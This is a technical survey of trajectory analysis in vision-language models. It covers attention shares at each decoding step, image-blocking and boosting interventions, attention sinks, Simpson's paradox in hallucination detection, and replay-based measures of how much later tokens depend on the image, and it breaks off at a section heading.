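# Analysing step-by-step generation in vision-language models as a trajectory

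## How a vision-language model generates text, and what a trajectory is

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Given a photograph and a question about it, the model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so an early mistake can affect later words. Most evaluations score only the finished answer, but trajectory analysis follows the whole series of steps. At each step, researchers record which parts of the input the model uses, what its internal vectors contain, or which answer the model gives if they stop it there. They hope to learn why a model describes objects that are not in the picture, and whether its answer is already fixed before it has made much use of the picture.

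### From picture to visual tokens

Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of vectors, one for each small patch. A projector, usually a very small network, converts those vectors to the size the language model uses for words. The language model, or decoder, processes the image and text as one sequence. In LLaVA, an early and much-copied example described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the projector is a single trainable matrix $W$. It maps the encoder's features $Z_v$ to $H_v = W Z_v$, and the vectors in $H_v$ are the visual tokens. The decoder handles visual tokens as it would words, even though they don't correspond to dictionary words. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the later Qwen2.5-VL also puts patch vectors into the context like the embedding (the input vector) of any other token.

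In Qwen3-VL, a model family used in much of the research, the projector compresses each block of 2 × 2 feature vectors into one visual token (Qwen, 2025). The 2-billion-parameter version cuts images into patches 16 pixels wide, according to the architecture list in *ReLoop-UME* (2026), so a photograph of 384 × 384 pixels makes 576 patches and 144 visual tokens. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three intermediate levels of the encoder and adds them to the decoder's vectors at its first three layers, a technique named DeepStack. The image therefore enters the model at four points, and removing it halfway through an answer requires dealing with all four.

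### Inside the decoder

The decoder is a stack of layers, 28 of them in the small Qwen3-VL. For every position in the sequence, visual or textual, it holds a vector, and each layer updates that vector. The vector for one position at one layer is a hidden state. Write $h_i^{(l)}$ for position $i$ after layer $l$, with $h_i^{(0)}$ the embedding. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) gives the update in two lines:

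$$a_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\le i}^{(l-1)})\big)$$

$$h_i^{(l)} = a_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(a_i^{(l)})\big)$$

Norm rescales a vector, and MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. For position $i$, the layer computes a query vector and scores how well it matches the key vector at every position up to and including $i$. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, then uses them to take a weighted sum of the value vectors at those positions. A layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. The subscript $\le i$ denotes the causal mask, which prevents each position from drawing on later ones. So if the image comes before the question in the sequence, the hidden states at the visual positions do not depend on the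 question.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at the newest position by one more matrix and applies a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Keys and values are linear projections of hidden states, $k = W_K h$ and $v = W_V h$ in the notation of *InfoFlow KV* (2026). Since later tokens cannot alter earlier positions, the software computes each key and value once and stores it in the key-value cache. Generation has two phases, prefill and decoding. Prefill processes the whole prompt, including the image, in one pass. Each decoding pass then processes one new token and adds its keys and values to the cache. Not every recent model fits this description. *ReLoop-UME* lists six of the 24 decoder layers in Qwen3.5-2B as using full attention. The other 18 use linear attention, which takes less computation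 and typically keeps a running summary of the past instead of a separate entry for each token.

### Three decoding steps

Suppose the 384-pixel photograph shows a red bus, and the request to describe it takes 16 text tokens. The 144 visual tokens bring the prompt to 160 positions. The model generates "A red bus".

| Step | New input | Positions already in the cache | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the whole prompt, ending in its last token | 0 | A |
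| 2 | A | 160 | red |
| 3 | red | 161 | bus |

At every step after the first, the input is the previous token and the output is the next one. A fourth pass would take in "bus" and produce a marker that ends the text. The probability of the full output $y$ given the prompt and image $x$ follows from the chain rule:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before step $t$. With made-up values of 0.5 for "A", 0.2 for "red" after "A", and 0.7 for "bus" after "A red", the caption has probability 0.07. The third factor already presupposes the second choice. Had the model picked "large" at step 2, the third pass would have begun from a different input, and every later hidden state would differ as well.

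A caption may take a dozen decoding steps, while a response that includes reasoning may take hundreds or thousands. Many models produce intermediate text before the answer, which the literature calls chain of thought and this report calls written reasoning. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) groups the 18 models it compares by how they were trained. Instruction-tuned models, such as Qwen3-VL-Instruct, are trained to follow requests but not explicitly trained in multi-step reasoning. They reason in writing if a prompt asks for it, usually briefly. Reasoning-trained models, such as Qwen3-VL-Thinking, have had further training that rewards or demonstrates long written reasoning before the answer.

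### Four things that bear the name "trajectory"

A generation trajectory is an ordered series with one entry for each decoding step, or for each step chosen as a checkpoint. Research traditions differ in what they use as entries, and results about one kind of entry do not carry over to the others.

In reinforcement learning, the entries of a trajectory are tokens. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) defines the state at step $t$ as the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, so a state here is a piece of text rather than a vector. The action is the next token, and the state and action together determine the next state.

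Interpretability researchers more often use "trajectory" to mean a series of hidden states. In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) takes the final-layer state at each generated token and calls the series $(h_0, h_1, \dots, h_T)$ a reasoning trajectory. This path is not smooth, though the word suggests it is. In text-only models, Anderson found that the angle between successive moves had an average cosine of about −0.4 in every domain, and interpreted this as oscillation inherent in how these models compute. But points drawn independently from the same distribution would give about −0.5, because a move away from an unusual point tends to lead back towards the middle. The model uses consecutive final-layer states to predict different next words, so large jumps between them are to be expected without any special dynamics.

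In a third usage, a trajectory runs through the model's layers instead of over time. Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, define the trajectory of token $i$ as its states from the first layer to the last, $h_i^{(0)}, h_i^{(1)}, \dots, h_i^{(L)}$. "Layer path" is a safer name. A layer path is not equivalent to the series of final states across tokens, although Cherukuri and Varshney treat it as such. It lies inside a single pass and always has the same length, whereas the series across tokens grows with the text and involves choosing a token at every step. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, store activations as a block of layers by tokens by features, in which a layer path runs along the layer axis and a generation trajectory along the token axis.

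Finally, the entries can be plain numbers. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues cut the written reasoning off after each step, append "Answer:", and read the probabilities of the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter, rescaled so that the options sum to one, gives a confidence trajectory $P_0, P_1, \dots, P_T$. These numbers come from side branches, because the model never wrote "Answer:" at those points in its own run. Wang and colleagues measure how closely a text-only model's arrangement of 1,024 captions agrees with an image model's arrangement of the matching pictures. This agreement is defined only for the whole set of examples, so its changes over a generation don't describe any individual run.

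### Replay

In an ordinary decoder, the weights, image, prompt and tokens so far determine every hidden state. Randomness enters only when the software samples the next token from the model's probabilities, and greedy decoding removes even that by always taking the most probable token. Once the tokens are recorded, the hidden states can therefore be recovered. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) argues that, with causal attention, the stored cache entries for the first $L$ positions are identical whatever comes after them. By the same reasoning, one pass over the finished text reproduces the hidden state the model had at each position while generating it. Researchers call this replay, or teacher forcing.

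Anderson's generate-then-extract procedure shows the bookkeeping. First let the model generate, and save the $T$ output tokens (the token numbers and not just the text, since splitting the text a second time can give different tokens). Then run the prompt of $P$ tokens and the output through the model together, and keep the final-layer states as a matrix $H$ with $P + T$ rows, counted from zero. The starting state is the one at the last prompt token, and the others follow:

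$$h_0 = H_{P-1}, \qquad h_t = H_{P-1+t} \quad (t = 1, \dots, T)$$

For a vision-language model, $P$ has to include the visual tokens, and the replay needs the same image. In the bus example $P$ is 160, so $h_0$ is row 159, "A" is row 160, "red" is row 161 and "bus" is row 162. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the final state of each token gives the distribution for the next token, so the state at "red" produced "bus". A detector that examines row 162 for signs that "bus" is an error is using a state that already includes "bus". To predict the error before it happens, the detector has to use row 161. The last row of $H$ is extra, because the model stopped generating without processing its final token.

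Rounding errors limit how exactly a run can be reproduced. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models and prompts on the same hardware in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, and between 49% and 100% of the greedy outputs differed. The texts typically diverged from a point where two candidate tokens were nearly tied. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports similar divergence between types of graphics processor and batch sizes, and almost none in 32-bit arithmetic. Replay is less affected because it supplies the recorded tokens, so a small error cannot lead to a different text. The recovered states are still approximate unless the format and hardware match. A simple way to check the replay of a greedy run is to compare the top prediction at each position with the recorded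 token, since the two should differ only at near-ties.

### What the answer leaves open

When a model is asked what colour the bus in a London street scene is, it may get "red" from the visual tokens in one run and, in another, from the words "London" and "bus", which often appear with "red" in text. The output is the same in both cases. A wrong guess produces a hallucination, which is output that describes something the image does not support, but a correct guess goes unnoticed. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks without telling the models. Four frontier systems, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy, and their written reasoning described the missing images in the same way as real ones. This shows how often the models can answer without the image, but a model that can guess may still use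 an image when there is one, so it does not show that the same share of ordinary answers ignores the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) acknowledges that the output of a run with the image cannot show whether the model used it, and instead compares that output with a run without the image.

Recording a model's internal states is useful, but it provides only observational evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung causal ladder to claims about models, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If a hidden state predicts refusal, a researcher may say that a small classifier, called a probe, can decode refusal from that state, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the state changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may claim an effect on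 the prompts tested. Claims on the top rung are about whether, for one particular prompt, a different state would have led to a different outcome. Evidence from a lower rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, show this risk in latent reasoning models, which reason in vectors instead of text. They found that patterns others had interpreted as signs of internal search also appeared in control models without the supposed mechanism.

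In an intervention, researchers deliberately change something in the model and observe the output. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the standard form, activation patching, with two prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". A third run uses the Colosseum prompt but replaces one hidden state with one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that state was enough to carry the difference in this context. If nothing changes, the state may still carry the information, because the model may hold the same information in several places, so that replacing one copy makes no difference. *PatchLens* is therefore a little quick to conclude that the information was elsewhere.

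Interventions on a generation need extra care because the tokens already written carry information forward. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, distinguish two ways of blocking access to the image. Lazy blocking sets only the current position's attention to the visual tokens to zero, so image content picked up by earlier words can still reach it. Total blocking does the same for every position after the image. Researchers can also intervene either during a replay, where the text is fixed and only the predictions can change, or during live generation, where the first changed word affects everything after it. The final difference in a live run therefore mixes the direct effect of the intervention with the effect of the new text.

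In the DeepStack design, the same picture reaches the model at every entry point, so a correct answer cannot reveal which entry supplied it, and only an intervention can. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, recoloured one object at some entries and not at others, then asked the model for its colour. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers changed when only the deeper entries received the new colour, and 5% when only the main entry did. In Qwen3-VL at 8 and 32 billion parameters, 65–74% changed when only the main entry received it, and none when only the deeper entries did. The team also switched off either the main entry or the deeper ones in the original model, and accuracy on questions about object attributes fell only from 79.5% to 76.1% at worst. Together, the two interventions show that the entry that determines the answer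 when the colours conflict is not necessarily one the model needs.

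## Attention at each step: where the model reads from

Because the picture can reach the next word only through attention, a natural first measurement is how the model divides its attention at each decoding step. The visual attention share is the fraction that falls on visual tokens. Write $A_t[l,h,j]$ for the weight that head $h$ of layer $l$ gives to position $j$ at step $t$, and $V$ for the set of visual positions. In a model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer, the share is

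$$\alpha_t(V) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j \in V} A_t[l,h,j]$$

The formula adds up the attention weights on all visual tokens, then averages over heads and layers. The same calculation also works for the instruction or for the words the model has already written, and the shares of all parts of the context add up to one.

The share counts only direct reading from the image, so it misses image content that arrives through earlier words. A large weight can also have little influence, since it adds almost nothing when the value vector is very short. In models that mostly use linear attention, few layers have such weights to average.

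### Fruit and arithmetic

In July 2026 Gupta and colleagues tracked these shares on a task where it is clear when the picture is needed. They paired each of 938 photographs of fruit with an unrelated arithmetic word problem. The model had to name the fruit and then answer the problem, in two sentences with fixed wording. Each part of the task depends on only one of the two inputs, so a rise in attention to either input is easy to explain. The team tested LLaVA-OneVision at 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-VL at 3 and 7 billion.

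Replies vary in length, so the seventh token may be the fruit in one reply and "is" in another. To average over replies, the team had Google's Gemini model label every output token with a role, such as the words leading up to the fruit, the fruit name, the transition between the two tasks, or the numerical answer. They also subtracted from each share of attention its mean over all steps and samples. They did this partly because the first token of the prompt, a marker that opens a turn, took about 0.3 of the attention in LLaVA-OneVision-7B despite having little or no content. Subtracting the mean removes a constant like that and leaves the changes.

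Attention to the image peaked at the fruit name, and attention to the word problem peaked at the numerical answer. The image peaks were not large, with the fruit name's image share 3.0 to 6.3 percentage points higher than that of the words just before it, depending on the model. When the team asked for the arithmetic first, the peaks came in the opposite order. Attention to the instruction rose at the start of the reply and again around the switch from one task to the next. Qwen2-7B, the text-only model on which LLaVA-OneVision-7B is built, showed much the same pattern when it had to solve a puzzle and identify a sport from a news item, so vision-language models probably inherit it.

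Attention to the image also stayed high one step after the fruit name, when "strawberry" was the input and the model was choosing what came next. A peak may therefore reflect the word the model has just written as well as the word it is choosing.

The arithmetic half of the task shows that attention can peak in the right place even when the answer is wrong. The models attended to the word problem at the right moment, but LLaVA-OneVision-7B gave the right number in only 3.8% of replies and Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 3.7%, because the fixed wording left no room for working.

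### Blocking attention at a single step

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the peaks matter by blocking attention to the image during generation. They tried lazy blocking (the current position only) and total blocking (every position after the image) at the step where the fruit name was due, which they identified by waiting for "is". The table gives the percentage of fruits named correctly.

| Image blocked | LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
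|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| at the fruit name, lazy | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| at the fruit name, total | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| in the words before it, total | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, one step of total blocking lowered accuracy from 64.9% to 15.0%, but blocking during the words "The fruit in the image is" did not lower it. The gap between lazy and total blocking suggests how much image content the model gets indirectly. In LLaVA-OneVision, the word problem and the instruction come after the image, so many later positions could have absorbed image content. Qwen2.5-VL puts the image near the end of the prompt, so only a few markers and the words already written come after it. Total blocking still lowered the 7-billion version's accuracy by 18 points more than lazy blocking did, so even those few positions seem to have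 held some information about the fruit.

The bottom row is harder to interpret than it looks. Total blocking affects positions the model has already processed, so the software has to recompute them. If it recomputes them again with the image visible when the block ends, only the words generated during the blocked steps carry over, and the block could hardly make the model worse at naming the fruit.

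Blocking the instruction at the handoff raised fruit accuracy in LLaVA-OneVision-7B from a baseline of 64.9% to 70.7%. The model had already named the fruit by then, so the gain must come from something other than better recognition, perhaps from the grading, which Gemini also did. Differences of five or six points in these results therefore mean little, but the drop to 15.0% is far larger.

The blocked models went wrong in different ways:

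- **Leakage.** In about half its replies, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B took a noun from the word problem and announced that the fruit in the image was "cats" or "exit C".
- **Guessing from language.** LLaVA-OneVision-7B fell back on common fruits. It called 104 of the 180 strawberry pictures bananas, and apples and bananas made up two thirds of the answers it still got right.
- **Denial.** Qwen2.5-VL-7B replied in about 44% of cases that the question was not applicable, often adding that there was no image.
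- **Recovery.** The Qwen models sometimes began with a denial and then corrected themselves, as in "not oranges; it is a close-up of oranges". The grader counted this as correct.

Models can recover because the block lasts for only one step and the image is available again at the next. This probably explains why LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, under total blocking, answered "strawberry" for 69 strawberry pictures and for no other picture. A model with no access to the image could not do that. But if it wrote "a" at the blocked step, it would have chosen "strawberry" at the next step, with the image available. The accuracies under blocking are therefore not a clean measure of how well the models guess.

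Other parts of the context also mattered. Blocking the instruction at the handoff reduced the rate at which the two models tested answered the arithmetic from about 84% to 0.2% and 1.2%. Blocking the models' own earlier words throughout made them produce loops such as "the fruit in the fruit in the fruit". These results are good evidence that the models need the instruction when they switch to the arithmetic, and this conclusion doesn't depend on a theory of what attention weights mean.

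### Boosting attention at the right moment

The opposite intervention multiplies the weights on one part of the context by a factor $\beta$ and then rescales all the weights so that they add up to one again. If that part had a share $\alpha$, every weight in it grows by the effective boost

$$\gamma = \frac{\beta}{(1-\alpha) + \beta\alpha}$$

With a share of 0.1 and a factor of 20, the denominator is 0.9 + 2 = 2.9. The effective boost is 20/2.9, or 6.9, and the new share is 0.69. The effective boost cannot exceed $1/\alpha$, because a share cannot exceed one. Gupta and colleagues used factors of 50 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B and 200 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At the average shares they recorded, about 0.07 to 0.08, these factors put roughly 80% and 94% of all attention on the chosen part, respectively. They found that accuracy hardly changed across a wide range of factors. This is partly because the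 effective boost is already close to its limit. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, doubling the factor from 200 to 400 raises the effective boost only from 13.1 to 13.5.

One test of boosting used pictures whose captions get a spatial relation wrong, for example by placing a cake above a banana when it is below. The model has to report both the relation in the picture and the one in the caption. Without boosting, LLaVA-OneVision-7B got both right in 21.3% of cases. Boosting the image at the first token of the picture's relation and the caption at the first token of the caption's relation raised this to 49.8%. Boosting the image at every step instead lowered it to 8.6%. The gain from timed boosting was smaller in the Qwen models, at 8.6 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 2.7 for the 7-billion one.

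This result is fairly strong evidence that the model's attention was in the wrong place at a particular step, since moving it at that step repaired many answers. It is a less clean test of timing, because the constant boost differed from the timed boost both in when it acted and in what it favoured. The constant boost favoured the image even while the model was reporting the caption, so it was bound to do badly on a task where half the answer is in the text. The timed boost also relies on a fixed reply format to identify the right token, which an ordinary description does not provide.

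### Does attention to the image fade?

In *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded the visual share as models wrote long descriptions of photographs. It fell steadily in all the models they tried. In *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026) found the same decline in Qwen2.5-VL-7B on mathematics problems with figures. Both teams interpret the decline as a loss of visual grounding and designed methods to counter it.

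Part of the decline is simple dilution, as Ma and colleagues themselves show. Attention weights add up to one however long the context is, so more text leaves less for everything else. Suppose the attention is uniform, with $N_v$ visual tokens, $N_p$ prompt tokens and $g$ tokens generated so far. The visual share is then

$$\frac{N_v}{N_v + N_p + g}$$

Consider a hypothetical model that attends equally to every token. With 1,000 visual tokens and 100 prompt tokens, the visual share of its attention starts at 1,000/1,100, or 91%. After 1,000 generated tokens, the share is 1,000/2,100, or 48%. It nearly halves even though the relative weighting of image and text tokens hasn't changed. The drop is steeper if each visual token gets less weight than a text token, which is plausible for image patches. At a tenth of the weight, the same 1,000 generated tokens reduce the share from 50% to 8%.

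A falling curve is therefore no evidence that the model increasingly favours text tokens over visual ones. Only a fall in the ratio of average weight per visual token to average weight per text token would indicate that, and in the two examples this ratio stays at 1 and 0.1 throughout. Dilution still affects the computation, because the visual value vectors contribute less to each sum. To test whether the next word also depends less on the picture, researchers remove or replace the image during generation.

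Dilution also complicates a finding from the fruit task. Gupta and colleagues report that attention to previously generated tokens rises steadily through a reply, and they take this as a sign that models actively use their own output. But the number of these tokens also rises, and subtracting a single mean for the whole reply does not correct for that increase. The loops that appeared under blocking are much better evidence for their claim.

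Dilution can only lower the visual share, so it can't explain the peaks at the fruit name. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, the same team asked two questions at once and found one rise in image attention at each answer. At the first answer, the image share was 10.6 points higher than in the words leading up to it in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, and 8.5 points higher in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The team contrasts this with earlier reports of steady decline, but both findings can be true. Li and colleagues averaged over many descriptions at the same point in the text, where one description may name an object and another may have "and", so the peaks were smoothed out. Averaging by role preserves them. Li and colleagues also used long texts, whereas the chart answers were limited to 128 tokens.

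### Attention sinks

The first token of the prompt, with its share of 0.3, is an attention sink, a token that receives much of the attention but has no relevant content. The usual explanation is that a head must distribute its attention even when no token is useful. When Gupta and colleagues blocked the first token throughout the reply, neither of the two models tested did any worse, so the token with the most raw attention can have little effect on performance.

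Sinks also occur among the visual tokens, which is a bigger problem for the visual share because a high share can then consist largely of attention to background. In *Look Clearly Before Answering*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined heads in a middle layer of LLaVA-1.5. In the heads dominated by sinks, the ten most attended patches were all background, and the patch that mattered got a tenth of their attention. They then deleted the most attended visual tokens and rescaled the rest. Scores on MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions about images, improved as they removed from two to ten tokens but declined when they removed more, because they were then deleting useful patches too.

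Sinks do not always absorb the attention that the image loses. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*, using 180 correct object mentions. They masked the object in the picture, kept the caption fixed, and compared the result with masking an area of the same size elsewhere. In one late head of LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention to the image fell from 0.264 to 0.206 and attention to the first token rose from 0.488 to 0.534. But in a head in the middle of the network, attention to the first token fell by 0.127, and most of that attention went to the object word itself.

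The first token comes before the image, so its key is the same in both runs because of the causal mask. Its attention weight can change only if the query changes or the other positions' scores change. Yang and colleagues attribute the rise in the first head to weaker competition from the visual tokens, and the fall in the second to a query that matches nearby words better. Averaging over heads can hide both changes because they go in opposite directions.

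### Low visual attention as a sign of hallucination

Many methods for reducing hallucination are based on the assumption that a model invents objects when it attends too little to the image. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) measured a visual attention ratio for each attention head and used it to tell real objects from hallucinated ones. In May 2026, Li and colleagues reported that hallucinated tokens were markedly more common among the 30% of tokens with the lowest visual share. But in *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (June 2026), Yu, Chen and colleagues compared 1,000 faithful and 1,000 hallucinated samples from LLaVA-1.5 and found that the two groups' distributions of overall visual attention largely overlapped.

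The teams disagree partly because they measured different things. Li and colleagues gave each token its own value, whereas Yu and colleagues gave each sample one value, taken at its last text position or averaged over the last 32. An average over 32 positions and all heads could easily hide a dip at a single object word, so Yu and colleagues' claim of a formal refutation goes too far. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the object words themselves in LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of 500 photographs. They found no systematic difference between real and hallucinated objects in layers 20–27, where attention to the image is strongest.

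The best explanation of the conflict comes from Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*. Attention to the image falls in the course of a description, and hallucinated objects tend to come late. A comparison that ignores position will therefore find less attention for hallucinated objects even if hallucination has nothing to do with it. In 5,000 descriptions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, real objects had the higher average overall, but at most individual positions hallucinated objects had as much attention or more. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when one pools the groups. Made-up numbers show how it works:

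| | Early mentions | Late mentions | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 0.30 (80 mentions) | 0.10 (20 mentions) | 0.26 |
| Hallucinated objects | 0.32 (20 mentions) | 0.12 (80 mentions) | 0.16 |

Hallucinated objects receive more attention than real ones in both columns but much less overall. Zohrabi and colleagues found a second confounding factor. The first mention of an object attracts more image attention than later mentions, and hallucinated objects are usually mentioned only once. When the team compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference between hallucinated and real objects largely disappeared.

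This considerably weakens the May result. Li and colleagues note that the hallucinated tokens clustered late in the text, where the share is low for every kind of token, and they show the association without holding position constant. A low share may still be a useful crude warning, since a late object with a low share is more likely to be wrong, but position alone would give nearly the same warning. Yang and colleagues measured this on more than 4,000 object mentions. Average attention to the image detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.81, while the position of the mention and the category of the object together reached 0.794 without access to the model's internals.

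The pattern of attention across heads is more informative than the average. The same team fitted a linear classifier to each head's attention to the image and to the first token, along with three measures of output confidence, so that each head could have its own positive or negative weight. The classifier reached 0.935, and 0.882 among mentions matched for category and position. Attention to the first token was higher for hallucinated objects in 455 heads and lower in the other 569, so its plain average is useless as a detector, at 0.504. The classifier shows that the pattern across heads is decodable, but not that it causes the hallucination. The masking test does not settle that either, because it removed real objects from view and did not involve naturally occurring hallucinations.

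Yu and colleagues also found that attention to the tokens before the image separated hallucinated from faithful samples with an AUROC of 0.82. They concluded that certain heads bypass the image and rely on the system instructions. The AUROC is probably too high, since they weighted each head by how well it separated those same samples. Their interpretation is also doubtful, because the tokens before the image include the first token of the prompt, and the heads may be using it as an attention sink rather than relying on the instructions.

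Masking the attended patches tests more directly whether attention leads to a hallucination. Wang and colleagues masked the patches that had received the most attention when the model named a hallucinated object, then had the model describe the picture again. In about two thirds of cases, the new description omitted the object. They attribute these cases to blurred or ambiguous regions, such as a round ceramic shape that the model misidentified as a bowl. In the remaining third, the object stayed in the description and attention moved to other patches. One example was a microwave that the model seemed to add because the scene was a kitchen. In these cases, the masked patches are very unlikely to have caused the hallucination. Their role in the other two thirds is less certain, because a new description of an altered picture may differ from the first sentence onward and omit the object for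 that reason.

### Sharp and diffuse attention

Some researchers measure how concentrated the attention is instead of how much there is. The intuition is that attention focused on one spot indicates that the model has identified what is there. Li and colleagues found that attention was more dispersed for hallucinated tokens. Chen and colleagues found the reverse: the ten most attended visual tokens held 35.8% of the attention in hallucinated responses, against 20.1% in faithful ones. But Li and colleagues studied object words in descriptions, while Chen and colleagues studied responses to yes/no questions and weighted attention by its estimated effect on the output. Li and colleagues' dispersion measure also mixes the spread of attention with its amount, because the weights add up to the share of attention on visual tokens instead of to one.

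Sinks are one possible explanation for the conflict, since a head fixed on a patch of background is as sharp as a head fixed on the right object. In any case, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* that sharpness did not predict correctness in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. Over 3,090 examples, correctness had a correlation of −0.012 with the entropy of the attention map and 0.001 with the number of separate regions in the map. A classifier trained on attention features from all 32 layers of one model did better (AUROC 0.725), so the features contained some information about correctness, but not in a form visible in a heat map.

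The same team then masked the 30% of patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and by 11.3 in PaliGemma. Masking a random 30% would also lower accuracy, and only the difference between the two drops would show how well attention identifies the patches that matter. Still, accuracy clearly depended on some of the patches the models attended to, although the shape of their attention did not predict whether the answer would be right.

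## Whether later steps still depend on the image

A model's visual dependence is how much its next-token prediction would change if the image were different. Attention weights show where the model reads from, but they don't measure this change. To measure it, researchers record the text the model writes with the real image, then replay the same text with the image altered or removed and compare the next-token predictions at every step. Since the text is identical in both runs, any difference between the predictions comes from the image.

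### Replaying the text with a different image

Let $p_t$ be the model's distribution over the next token at step $t$ with the real image, and $\tilde p_t$ the distribution after the same words with the altered image. There are two common ways to compare them:

$$f_t = \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max p_t \neq \arg\max \tilde p_t\big]$$

$$d_t = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, m_t) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p_t \,\|\, m_t), \qquad m_t = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_t + \tilde p_t)$$

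The flip $f_t$ is 1 if the most likely token changes and 0 if it doesn't, and its average over many steps is the flip rate. The Jensen-Shannon divergence $d_t$ is the mean of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences from each distribution to the average of the two, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$. With natural logarithms, $d_t$ ranges from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap.

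Here is a made-up example with a vocabulary of two words:

| | Real image | Altered image | Flip | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear favourite | red 0.90, blue 0.10 | red 0.60, blue 0.40 | no | 0.063 |
| Near-tie | red 0.52, blue 0.48 | red 0.48, blue 0.52 | yes | 0.0008 |

For the clear favourite, the average distribution is 0.75 for "red" and 0.25 for "blue". The two KL divergences from it are 0.072 and 0.054, with a mean of 0.063. The image clearly affects the prediction here, but the top word stays the same. In the near-tie, a mean divergence about 80 times smaller is enough to flip the top word. The flip rate therefore misses large changes when one word is a strong favourite and counts trivial changes when two words are nearly tied, which is a good reason to report both measures.

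*ReMAP* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) is mainly about a system that lets a model request visual information while it reasons, but the researchers first measured how much an ordinary model still depends on its original images. They replayed 697 reasoning texts by a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, replacing every image with either a blank one or a copy with shuffled patches. They then sorted the positions in each text into eight bins, from beginning to end.

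| Questions | Altered image | Flip rate in the first bin | Flip rate in the last bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| V\*Bench (small details) | shuffled | 15.43% | 2.36% |
| BLINK (visual perception) | shuffled | 13.27% | 2.45% |
| MuirBench (several images) | shuffled | 7.43% | 1.96% |
| All three | shuffled | 11.73% | 2.25% |
| All three | blank | 14.82% | 2.50% |

The mean Jensen-Shannon divergence with shuffled images also fell, from 0.0320 to 0.0039. The decline appears on more than one benchmark and with more than one way of altering the image, so it is solid evidence that the model's later predictions change less when the image changes.

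Jiang and colleagues caution that both measures give the size of the image's influence but not its direction. They also examined the log probability of the recorded word. The pooled change was only −0.02, with a confidence interval that included zero, and V\*Bench had the opposite sign from the other two benchmarks. If the recorded text was decoded greedily, its words are the top predictions with the real image, so a flip always means that the recorded word is no longer the top prediction. But that word may have been wrong, so a flip counts the same whether the image informed the model or misled it.

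The flip rate may also decline because the earlier text already contains information from the image. The model wrote the recorded text with the real image, so replaying that text with an altered image still supplies some of the original content. Once the model has written "a red bus", for example, it will probably write "red" at the next mention of the colour, whatever image the replay supplies. The end of a reasoning text also tends to contain stock phrases that introduce the answer, and these hardly depend on any image. A low flip rate near the end therefore means that the image adds little to what the text already implies, but the model may still have the image information.

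### Divergence from word to word

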